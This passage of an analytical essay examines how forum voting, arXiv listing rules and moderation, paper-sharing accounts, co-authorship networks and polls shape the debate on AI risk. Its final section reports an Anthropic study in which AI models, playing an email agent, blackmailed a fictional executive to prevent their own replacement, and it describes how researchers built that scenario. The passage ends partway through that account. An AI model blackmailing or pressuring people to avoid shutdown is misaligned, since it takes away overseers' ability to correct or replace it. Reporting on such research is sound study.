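The clearest distortion in the EA Forum's records is in which topics rank highest. The ten posts from 2022 with the most karma were all about the EA community itself, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Two members of the team that runs the site explained that nearly every user has an opinion about the community, but few can assess a specialised post.

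Suppose a forum counts every vote as one point and ranks posts by their total. One post accuses an AI safety organisation of treating its staff badly. It gets 280 upvotes and 120 downvotes, for a score of 160. Another post reports a flaw in a method of testing whether AI models deceive their users. Only 60 people understand it well enough to vote, and all of them upvote it, so it scores 60. The forum gives the first post more prominence, even though 30 percent of its voters downvoted it and nobody downvoted the second.

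This happens even if everyone votes honestly and independently. It also rewards writers for choosing subjects that need no expertise. In the debate about AI risk, a post on whether a company's chief executive is trustworthy will probably attract more votes than one on the conditions under which a safety method fails. Readers then see less of the detail they need for a nuanced view. They may also get a false impression of what the community cares about, as the EA Forum's team warned, because people judging a forum often start with its top posts.

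Some users defend the pattern, arguing that high karma is a good guide to what a general reader will find interesting and that few people want a front page full of technical papers they can't follow. The forum has tried to compensate by ranking community posts lower, which makes specialised work easier to find. But this does not change the karma authors receive, so they still have an incentive to write about the community.

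### Separating agreement from quality

When a forum has only one type of vote, a downvote can mean that the voter thinks a comment is badly argued or that they think it is wrong. In 2022, LessWrong added a separate vote on comments for agreement or disagreement, and the EA Forum introduced agreement votes the same year. Agreement votes appear next to karma but do not count towards it or affect the automatic limits on new users.

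Suppose a sceptic argues in a comment that AI systems would not resist being switched off. Twenty people read it, all with votes worth one point. Eight agree, and 12 disagree but find the argument useful. If everyone uses a single vote to express agreement, the comment scores −4 and drops down the page. With separate votes for usefulness and agreement, it can get 20 karma and an agreement score of −4. Readers will then see the comment and know that most voters disagreed with its conclusion.

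LessWrong users disagreed about the separate agreement vote when it arrived. Some were relieved that they could reward a good argument without endorsing it. Others disliked having to make two judgements about every comment, or thought that a quick click on "disagree" would replace written objections, in which people have to explain themselves. Another user argued that true comments should appear higher, since people would rather read them.

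Agreement scores can also be hard to interpret. Strong votes count for more here too, so a score of 9 may come from nine people or from one veteran user's strong vote. When agreement votes began, they applied only to comments, so a reader who disliked the conclusion of a full post about AI risk had only one kind of vote.

The evidence on whether people keep the two judgements apart is mixed. At the end of 2022, an EA Forum user plotted karma against agreement for that year's comments and found a strong relationship. This could mean that people upvote what they agree with, but good comments may also be more likely to be right. Readership could also explain the relationship, because a comment that more people see will collect more of both kinds of vote.

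The same user found exceptions, including a comment with strong agreement and heavily negative karma, so at least some people use the two votes differently. Another reader noticed that nearly all the comments with the highest agreement defended the movement or its leaders against criticism. People may have cast those agreement votes out of loyalty, which does less harm than loyal karma voting because agreement votes don't move a comment up the page.

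None of this shows whether dissenting comments get more karma than they would have without the agreement vote. The forums could test this by removing the agreement buttons from a random selection of discussions and comparing the karma of dissenting comments there with that of dissenting comments elsewhere.

### Sceptical and alarmed posts about AI risk

None of these studies compares the karma of sceptical and alarmed posts about AI risk, so they can't show whether votes on the two forums favour one side. In its post on rate limits, LessWrong's team gives its impression that well-argued posts against the site's consensus usually get many upvotes, and that people who complain of being downvoted for disagreeing have mostly argued badly or repeated old points.

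But the team also says that readers usually upvote weak posts somewhat if they support the consensus and downvote them somewhat if they oppose it. Since many people on LessWrong take existential risk seriously, a mediocre post that dismisses the risk will probably do worse than a mediocre one that stresses it. Most posts on any site are closer to mediocre than excellent, so this difference could affect far more writers than the warm reception of the best dissenting posts.

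The team gives two examples of successful criticism. Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk, was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site. Paul Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky also did very well. But both writers were well known to LessWrong's readers, and Christiano shares the view that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their success is poor evidence of how readers would treat an unknown engineer who thinks the whole worry is mistaken.

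A fair comparison would need people to rate a large sample of posts for position and quality without seeing the scores or the authors' names. Researchers could then check whether sceptical posts get less karma than alarmed ones of the same quality by authors with similar reputations. The comparison would still leave out posts that sceptics never wrote because they expected downvotes, and arguments that critics such as Timnit Gebru make on other sites.

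## Visibility and gatekeeping on preprint servers

arXiv has no likes or karma, and its lists don't depend on what software expects a reader to enjoy. The site still affects which research people notice, because every list has a top and a bottom and because volunteer moderators decide what may appear. Since late 2025, arXiv has also tightened its rules several times, mainly to cope with a flood of papers that people wrote with AI.

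### The daily list

On weekdays, arXiv announces new papers in each subject by email and on its website. In *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, Haque and arXiv founder Ginsparg (2009) describe how this worked in the early 2000s. Papers that arrived by 4 p.m. US Eastern time went out that evening, and later ones waited for the next list. Each list ran roughly in order of arrival, so a paper submitted just after the deadline had a good chance of appearing first on the next list. The lists included full abstracts, so a typical screen showed only two papers at a time, while the astrophysics list averaged about 30.

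Authors had noticed this. In astrophysics, they submitted five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the half-hour after the deadline.

Haque and Ginsparg counted the citations that 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 had received by August 2008, to see whether position mattered in the long run. The median paper in first position had 83 percent more citations than papers lower down, which is surprising because a paper holds its position for only a day and the archive keeps no record of it.

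Authors may save the top spot for their best work, which would have attracted citations anyway. Haque and Ginsparg call this self-promotion. Readers may also cite a paper partly because they happened to see it, which is a visibility effect. To help separate the two, the researchers compared papers by submission time, assuming that authors who submitted within ten minutes of the deadline were mostly aiming for the top and that those who submitted more than half an hour after it did not care about position. They left out the papers in between. Some of the indifferent authors came first anyway, on days when few people submitted early or when an administrator removed a paper above theirs. The median paper among these 147 accidental first places had 44 percent more citations than papers lower down.

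The same pattern appeared in two areas of particle physics, and in downloads during the first few weeks:

| Advantage of first position | Citations, all papers | Citations, accidental | Early downloads, all papers | Early downloads, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| Particle physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

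Self-promotion was the stronger effect. Astrophysics papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted after the first half-hour. Authors seem to be decent judges of their own work, although about a tenth of the papers they deliberately got listed first received at most one citation.

The accidental papers were not a perfectly random sample, because working hours affect when people submit. Papers from Asia had fewer citations on average and tended to arrive at times that put them in the middle of the list. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) therefore compares papers from the same region. Among European papers in particle theory, those in first place by accident had a median of 12 citations and those in the middle had 8, so geography cannot explain the whole gap.

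The downloads suggest how one day at the top of the listing could matter years later. A few of the extra readers may have cited the paper, and other people may have found it through those citations. An early upvote on Reddit can lead to more upvotes in much the same way.

### Reading from the bottom

Papers at the end of the list also received more citations than those in the middle. In particle phenomenology, papers in last position had a median of 12 citations, twice as many as papers in the middle. Some readers may skim the middle and pay attention again near the end. Others read the list backwards, because arXiv also had a page that showed the past five days' papers with the latest arrivals first.

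One page on the preprint server's website put papers submitted just after the daily deadline at the bottom. About 85 percent of the computer scientists who used the website read the daily papers on that page, compared with fewer than a fifth of the particle physicists. A computer scientist who submitted just after the deadline, hoping to be listed first, would therefore have been listed last on the page most colleagues read.

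These logs are more than twenty years old, and Haque and Ginsparg did not measure citations in computer science, so the findings are not a sound basis for timing a paper on AI risk. The page layout matters more for the quality of debate, because it showed only titles and authors, and readers had to click to see an abstract. Readers who choose by title and name will probably favour striking claims and famous people, and they may miss the conditions of a finding, which are usually in the abstract.

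Lists have also become much longer. In 2009, arXiv was receiving about 64,000 papers a year. It received more than 82,000 in September and October 2026 alone, or nearly 1,900 for every weekday. Researchers can still read the list for a small subject, but many people who follow AI rely on others to pick out papers.

### Accounts that share papers

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X users, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the only people they found who regularly shared new preprints with a large audience without mainly promoting their own work. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. They posted half of these papers within a day of release.

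The researchers paired each shared paper with a similar one that the accounts had not shared, matching them on nine characteristics. Both papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, with similar numbers of authors and similar author citation records. From the remaining candidates, the researchers chose the paper closest in topic. They measured topic similarity with a program that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers.

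| Account | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

The shared papers might have been better. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given to the two papers in a pair and found no significant difference, but they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs.

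Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. AK and Komatsuzaki choose papers they expect people to like, and a surprising result or popular free software would attract citations without their help. The nine characteristics don't include either of these or the laboratory's fame. A paper introducing a new Google model could easily be matched with one that has equally well-cited authors but far less public interest.

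Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for such hidden differences. Before the correction, the papers that the accounts shared were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half. The researchers used review scores as a check, because a paper's quality should affect both its scores and its citations, but a post on X should not change the scores. They treated any advantage in scores as a sign of hidden differences and subtracted it. The estimated effect of sharing shrank but stayed above zero. The correction works only if the hidden differences affect scores and citations equally. Hype probably increases citations more than review scores, so the corrected estimate may still be too high.

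If the effect is real, two people have considerable influence over what AI researchers read. Both mostly shared papers from American institutions, though the data on authors' locations were incomplete. Weissburg and colleagues studied machine learning in general and did not look separately at papers on AI risk. A curator who enjoys alarming results could make them better known than later corrections, without posting anything false.

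### Trials of tweeting

Researchers can avoid hidden differences between tweeted and untweeted papers by choosing at random which papers to tweet. Weissburg and colleagues cite two trials in other fields that did this and found no significant gain in citations. Tonia and colleagues published one in a public health journal in 2016, and Branch and colleagues posted the other on the biology server bioRxiv in 2023.

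These trials are better evidence about cause than the matched comparison, but their results may not apply to AI. Machine learning researchers use X more than researchers in most other fields, and they publish so quickly that a post may reach people just as they are deciding what to cite. AK and Komatsuzaki also have unusually large audiences. But the matched comparison may mostly reflect the two curators' skill at spotting papers that would have done well anyway.

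A trial in AI would be fairly easy to run. A curator could list 800 papers worth sharing, toss a coin for each and post only those that come up heads. By the rule of thumb for the feed experiments, 400 papers in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. AK posted about 160 papers a month during the study period, so posting 400 at that rate would take under three months, plus a year or two for citations to accumulate.

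More readers do not always mean more citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe an experiment in which journals made randomly chosen articles free to read. People downloaded those articles more often but were no more likely to cite them a year later. News coverage, however, may increase citations. They also describe a study in which articles that a newspaper covered got more citations than usual, but articles it picked for coverage during a distribution strike did not. The newspaper picked both groups in the same way, so the publicity itself probably caused the extra citations.

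Citations measure attention rather than accuracy. Many credit work that the citing paper builds on, but people also cite papers to refute them or because everyone else does. A paper that gives a badly overconfident date for the arrival of AGI could collect hundreds of citations from critics. The evidence on list positions and curators therefore concerns which papers become well known, and it cannot establish whether those papers are better calibrated than the rest.

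### Rules against the flood

arXiv's moderators check that a submission is original enough and of interest to researchers, but they do not review it as a journal would. They have even let through a rebuttal that its author meant as a joke. According to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, there are about 300 of them, all volunteers. In September 2026, that meant about 135 submissions each.

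| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the two-paper limit | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years to September 2024 and nearly doubled again in the next two. Submissions in its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years (Avasthi, 2026). arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. It objects to narrow papers with little content, dense papers written by a language model, and single studies split into several papers.

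The first new rule, in October 2025, applied only to computer science. arXiv stopped accepting review articles, which summarize existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". It described the change as stricter enforcement of its existing rules.

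In January 2026, arXiv made it harder for newcomers to post. Gault (2026) reports that first-time authors, who previously needed only an academic email address, now need an endorsement from someone who has already published there.

Since May, authors who submit papers with unchecked AI output to arXiv have risked a year's suspension. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban also catches only authors careless enough to leave such evidence, and it does not prohibit badly overconfident forecasts.

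On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions set a record in October, the limit's first month, and were 4 percent above September's. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But the limit is easy to get around, because it counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. Suppose that 100 people would each submit one paper in a month and five people would each submit six, for a total of 130. If those five submit only two each, the total falls to 110. If each of them also has two co-authors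 submit the other four papers, it stays at 130.

Other servers have gone further. The Center for Open Science stopped taking submissions to its general preprint server in August 2025. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, paused submissions of papers about AI. Because the pause applied to the subject however a paper was written, it would have held up a careful study of AI risk along with the filler. In March 2026, SocArXiv released an AI policy meant to reduce machine-written text and encourage authors to be honest about their tools. Price (2026) quotes SocArXiv as saying it is happy to turn away work that fits better elsewhere, such as on aiXiv, which accepts papers by language models.

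### What the rules mean for writing on AI risk

Few people who write about AI risk need to post more than two papers a month. The rule on reviews and position papers affects them more, because much of their work is argument or survey. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so authors have to reason about how a very capable system would behave or weigh what others have found.

arXiv makes an exception for research papers on the social impact of technology, which need no prior peer review. A study of bias in hiring software should qualify. It is less clear what happens to an argument that advanced AI would resist correction, since one moderator might see research on the effects of technology and another an opinion piece. The exception may therefore help the ethics camp more than the safety camp, because researchers can collect data on harms that have already happened.

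The rule also gives authors a reason to make an argument look like a research result. A philosopher could add a small mathematical model with guessed probabilities, and a computer scientist could add a quick test of a chatbot. Either addition might improve the paper by forcing its author to be specific. But putting a guess through a formula can also make it look more certain than it is, and readers may then trust it too much.

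Peer review often takes months, so a survey of methods for detecting deception in AI models could be out of date before a journal accepts it. This delay matters because surveys are among the papers most likely to compare conflicting findings. But reviewers may also make papers more nuanced by having authors answer objections and state when their claims hold. Nobody appears to have measured whether the delay or the added nuance has the larger effect on writing about AI risk.

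Authors who don't want to wait can post the same argument on LessWrong, a company's blog or X, where votes or predicted reactions determine how many people see it. Weak arguments would still circulate, and some strong ones would lose the chance to appear in an archive that researchers in every camp use. Critics of arguments for existential risk might lose less than proponents, since Swoboda and colleagues found that critics seldom write for journals anyway.

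The endorsement rule is harder on people from outside the field, such as lawyers or economists writing about AI for the first time. They need to know an established author or persuade a stranger to vouch for them. Since safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together, a newcomer's contacts may all belong to one camp. An endorser does not have to agree with a paper, but people are probably quicker to help someone whose work they like. Karma gives established LessWrong members a similar influence over newcomers, but on arXiv one willing endorser is enough, however many people dislike the paper.

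To measure these effects, researchers would need to know which papers arXiv rejected. They can count the papers on AI risk that appeared before and after October 2025, but a drop could mean that moderators rejected more papers or that authors stopped submitting them. With a list of rejected titles, researchers could check how many appeared elsewhere and whether moderators rejected papers from one side of the debate more often.

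### Filtering or openness

The argument for filtering is mostly about fairness to other authors. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. Good papers can then wait days or weeks. Readers also have limited time, and empty papers push better ones further down the list.

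Cutts adds that publishing more papers is not the same as making progress, and compares the limit to a pen-pal app that deliberately delays letters. Cutts thought harder about what to write because a follow-up would take days. If researchers respond to the limit similarly, they may combine scattered results into one paper and include evidence against their conclusions. But this is one person's experience with letters, and researchers under pressure to publish may send their extra papers to another server.

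Avasthi, an advocate of preprints, objects that the limit punishes everyone for what a few people do. It slows down a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, while an organization that mass-produces papers can rotate its submitters. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so authors have a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. That could discourage unusual arguments about AI risk more than routine ones. The limit also undermines what Avasthi sees as the purpose of a preprint server, to let authors decide when work is ready to share. Null results and small corrections often can't be published elsewhere, and they are useful in a debate where a dramatic finding can spread long before anyone has tried to repeat it.

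Part of the disagreement is about what arXiv is for. One specialist quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) called arXiv's position "tricky" because its mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality. But readers and journalists often take an arXiv paper more seriously than a blog post, and that reputation depends on some filtering.

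Dietterich's description of the problem supports Avasthi's point that the remedy should target the authors who cause it. The year-long bans do this, as did the old practice of letting moderators limit individual authors, but both require moderators to review each case. A uniform limit takes almost no effort to apply, which is a good reason to use it temporarily but not to keep it.

Avasthi would rather have AI do the checking. Software could test whether a paper's statistics follow from its data. Papers that link their claims to data, code and records of how the authors worked would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This might suit experimental research on AI safety well, but an argument about whether a future system would resist correction has no data to link to, so it would have to wait however well reasoned it was.

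## Measurements of how divided the AI risk debate is

A debate can be divided because people hold different views, because they belong to separate social circles, or because each side believes the other despises it. These don't always occur together. Researchers have measured disagreement and separation in the AI risk debate fairly directly, but the evidence on perceived hostility comes from research on other topics.

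### Who writes papers together

The ethics and safety camps each have an academic field behind them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often the two fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that were mainly about safety or ethics, and linked any two people who had written one of these together. After they removed people with only one such paper, the network had 4,564 authors.

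Their main measure, homophily, is the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field. It was 83.1 percent overall, compared with about 51 percent if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. It was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Both are below the overall figure because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' percentages. The figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two fields.

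Few authors connect AI safety and ethics research, mostly because a few prolific people link everyone in co-authorship networks generally. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1 percent of these chains, and the top 1 percent were on 58 percent. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent of the chains.

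The safety and ethics fields are also closer than the homophily figure suggests. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5 percent when field labels were assigned at random. They connected only 15 percent of pairs within ethics.

### What counts as safety or ethics

These figures depend on how Roytburg and Miller classified authors. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, searched the papers for them, and used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. They then scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored authors by their papers.

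The safety list includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "interpretability", "testing" and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into breaking its rules. The ethics list includes "racial bias" and "labor rights", but also "copyright" and "deepfakes". A paper on chatbots that spread misinformation counts as ethics, or as mixed if it also mentions jailbreaking. Someone who studies jailbreaking may have no opinion about human extinction, so the network is better evidence about two research fields than about the camps that argue on X.

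Only 9.5 percent of the papers used terms from both lists, but 51 percent of the authors in the network had used both at some point. The measure must have assigned many of that 51 percent to a single field. Two people who had each used terms from only one list could never form a link between the fields, because their joint paper would appear in both their records. Roytburg and Miller therefore overstate the separation when they describe the 83 percent as links among people "exclusively focused" on one field.

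The method also produces some of the homophily itself. If four people write two papers on jailbreaking together, the method classifies all four as safety researchers because of those papers, then counts all six links between them as links within safety. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share. A fairer test would classify each author using only papers written without the co-author in question. The separation would probably remain, but it might be much smaller.

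Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, since people who never write together may still read, cite and argue with each other. The study left out journals and arXiv preprints, where researchers publish many of their arguments about existential risk.

### Where experts' arguments diverge

*Why They Disagree* (September 2026 version) examines disagreement about the effects of AI among guests of the Lex Fridman Podcast, who typically talk for two or three hours. Three business-school researchers used language models to summarize what each guest said on the subject in nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026, and to break it into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their work and decided on the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically resting on about five premises each.

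The split on existential risk mentioned earlier, with 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral, suggests a sharply divided debate. But it doesn't show how many people hold each view, because one guest can contribute several conclusions, and a few guests reached both optimistic and pessimistic ones. The labels also don't show how far apart the views are. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent could both count as pessimists, though the first may be closer to an optimist who says 1 percent. And because the host chose the guests, the split can't show how common each view is among experts.

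The models then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, a total of 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The figure was only 37 percent for arguments about jobs and 26 percent for arguments about AI and human relationships, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

For each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. The researchers compared these with the root disagreements expected if speakers disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

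| Type of premise | Expected share of root disagreements on existential risk | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many good AI systems would restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and no second chance after a failure. LeCun also points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy would reply that this doesn't help if nobody survives the mistake.

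Definitions account for the remaining 4 percent or so of root disagreements. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use terms such as "catastrophic" loosely, but a guest with three hours and a host who asks follow-up questions has more time to explain a term than someone writing a short post. Confusion over words may therefore cause a larger share of the arguments on X.

The method has weaknesses. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later comparisons. The models also had to infer premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5 percent of the premises about values. If they missed some value premises, the study understates moral disagreement. The result is more credible because a separate project, in which forecasters with opposing views argued for months, also traced their dispute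 mainly to differences over forecasts and causes.

If it is right, evidence could settle part of the dispute, since forecasts can be checked against what happens. The researchers worry that the disagreement could instead harden into one about identity and values, which evidence would do little to resolve.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Each camp accuses the other of taking attention from its cause. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation made against the safety camp in three survey experiments with 10,800 American and British participants between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various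 risks.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. Ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

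One result suggests that reading about existential risk does distract people from immediate harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But testing many hypotheses, as they did, produces some significant results by chance, and after they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no drop. The evidence against distraction is therefore fairly good, though not unanimous.

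But the experiments test a different claim from the one many critics make. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the Distraction Argument as a claim about investment, the influence of technology executives, how companies frame public discussion, and what legislators work on. None of these depends directly on how ordinary readers rate risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

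Rating scales also let people give every risk a high score, whereas a legislature has limited time and a feed has only one top position. If X puts a post about extinction at the top, a post about biased hiring software has to go lower, however much readers care about both. One survey with five headlines can't measure the effect of months of such a feed.

### What the public thinks

The people who argue about AI online are a small and unusual group. Among Americans overall, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, and nearly all of the increase came by 2023.

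Very few Americans want AI to develop faster. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An earlier Pew survey offered "not sure" as an answer, and 2 percent chose "too slowly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Accelerationists are thus far more prominent on X than their share of the public would suggest. But many Americans worry about jobs or privacy, so these results don't mean that most are "doomers".

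The wording of survey questions makes a large difference to the results. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to dread. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys to get around this problem and found more negative than positive views in every one. But Americans may be unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

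The parties now differ, though many people in each are worried about AI. The table includes a September poll from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | Gottfried and colleagues |
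| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | Gottfried and colleagues |

Some of these gaps are new. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 50 and 51 percent. Pew asked a different question from the one behind the 2026 figures, so comparing the two can't show a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

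Part of the shift may come from distrust of a government run by the other party and have little to do with AI. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the reverse was true. But a gap also opened over AI companies, which the two parties had distrusted equally in 2024. The September polls may also partly reflect the news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI industry that month.

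AI is not yet strongly identified with either party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle AI better. About eight in ten adults say it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agree on this.

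### Overestimated hostility

None of these studies measures affective polarization between the camps, or how each camp thinks the other feels. Research on other topics suggests that people would overestimate the hostility. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues found that Americans thought, on average, that 43 percent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true figure was about 3 percent.

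Readers can easily overestimate how many users are hostile, because they see posts and not the people who never post. Suppose that 3 users in 100 write 20 hostile posts a week each, and the other 97 write one civil post each. Hostile posts then make up 60 of 157, or 38 percent, even if the platform's ranking doesn't favour them. A reader who assumes each post is from a different person will think that more than a third of users are hostile.

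Readers also misjudge individual posts. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they wrote certain tweets, then asked other people to judge the outrage in those tweets. Readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, especially readers who often used social media to learn about politics. Some writers may have played down their anger. In further experiments, seeing more outrage in individuals led people to think whole groups were more hostile and extreme.

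Hoes and Gilardi's study showed that people can worry about both current AI threats and existential risk, but the wording of its announcement still gave offence. Hoes wrote on X that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blogger who worries about existential risk welcomed the study's finding but called that phrase "beyond obnoxious" and took it as a sign of bias.

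Researchers could measure such misperceptions cheaply by asking safety advocates and accelerationists how warmly they feel towards each other and how warmly they think the other side feels towards them. If each side rated its warmth towards the other at 45 out of 100 but expected the other side's rating to be 15, both would be greatly overestimating the other's hostility.

### Platforms as a cause

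Other explanations fit these divisions just as well as the influence of the platform X. Safety and ethics researchers have separate conferences, university departments and sources of funding, any of which could keep them from writing together. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 1,349 of the papers came from two ethics conferences, and people often find co-authors at the conferences they attend. The safety camp also grew out of a mailing list older than both X and LessWrong.

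The podcast guests stated their opposing views in long conversations without votes or length limits, so the disagreement doesn't depend on those features. Platforms may still have influenced the guests beforehand, or helped some of them become well known enough to be invited. The transcripts don't show whether a guest who sounds certain learned to sound that way on X or was always certain.

Polls also can't easily separate the effect of platforms from that of other changes. Between 2023 and 2026, while liberals became more worried about AI, AI systems improved greatly, the presidency changed hands and X revised its ranking, all of which happened to everyone at once. Comparing people who use X with people who don't would not solve the problem, because those who already worry about AI may go there to read about it. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random, so their experiments can establish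 a cause, but they varied the content of headlines, not the way a site selects or rewards them.

Tracking a few thousand newcomers to the debate over several years would at least show whether their opinions diverged before or after they joined a site. Researchers would record whom the newcomers followed, what they believed and how they felt about each camp. To separate the effect of the site's ranking from the effect of the people newcomers interact with there, researchers would still have to assign some of them a different feed.

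## Research findings that changed as they spread

A finding about AI usually reaches the public in steps, from a paper to a blog post, then to posts on X, newsletters and news stories. Comparing the versions shows which of the finding's conditions disappeared and at which step. Three findings from 2025 became famous enough to compare this way: tests in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive, puzzles on which "reasoning" models failed, and a graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

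### Models that blackmailed an executive

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a technical report known as a system card. The card described a simulation in which the model blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown, and this detail attracted wide attention. A month later, Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several companies.

Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that handled email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers also instructed the model to serve American interests, while the company was turning away from that goal. To rule out honest options, they wrote emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach and that Kyle's likely successors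 agreed with the plan. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they kept revising the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models more likely to misbehave.

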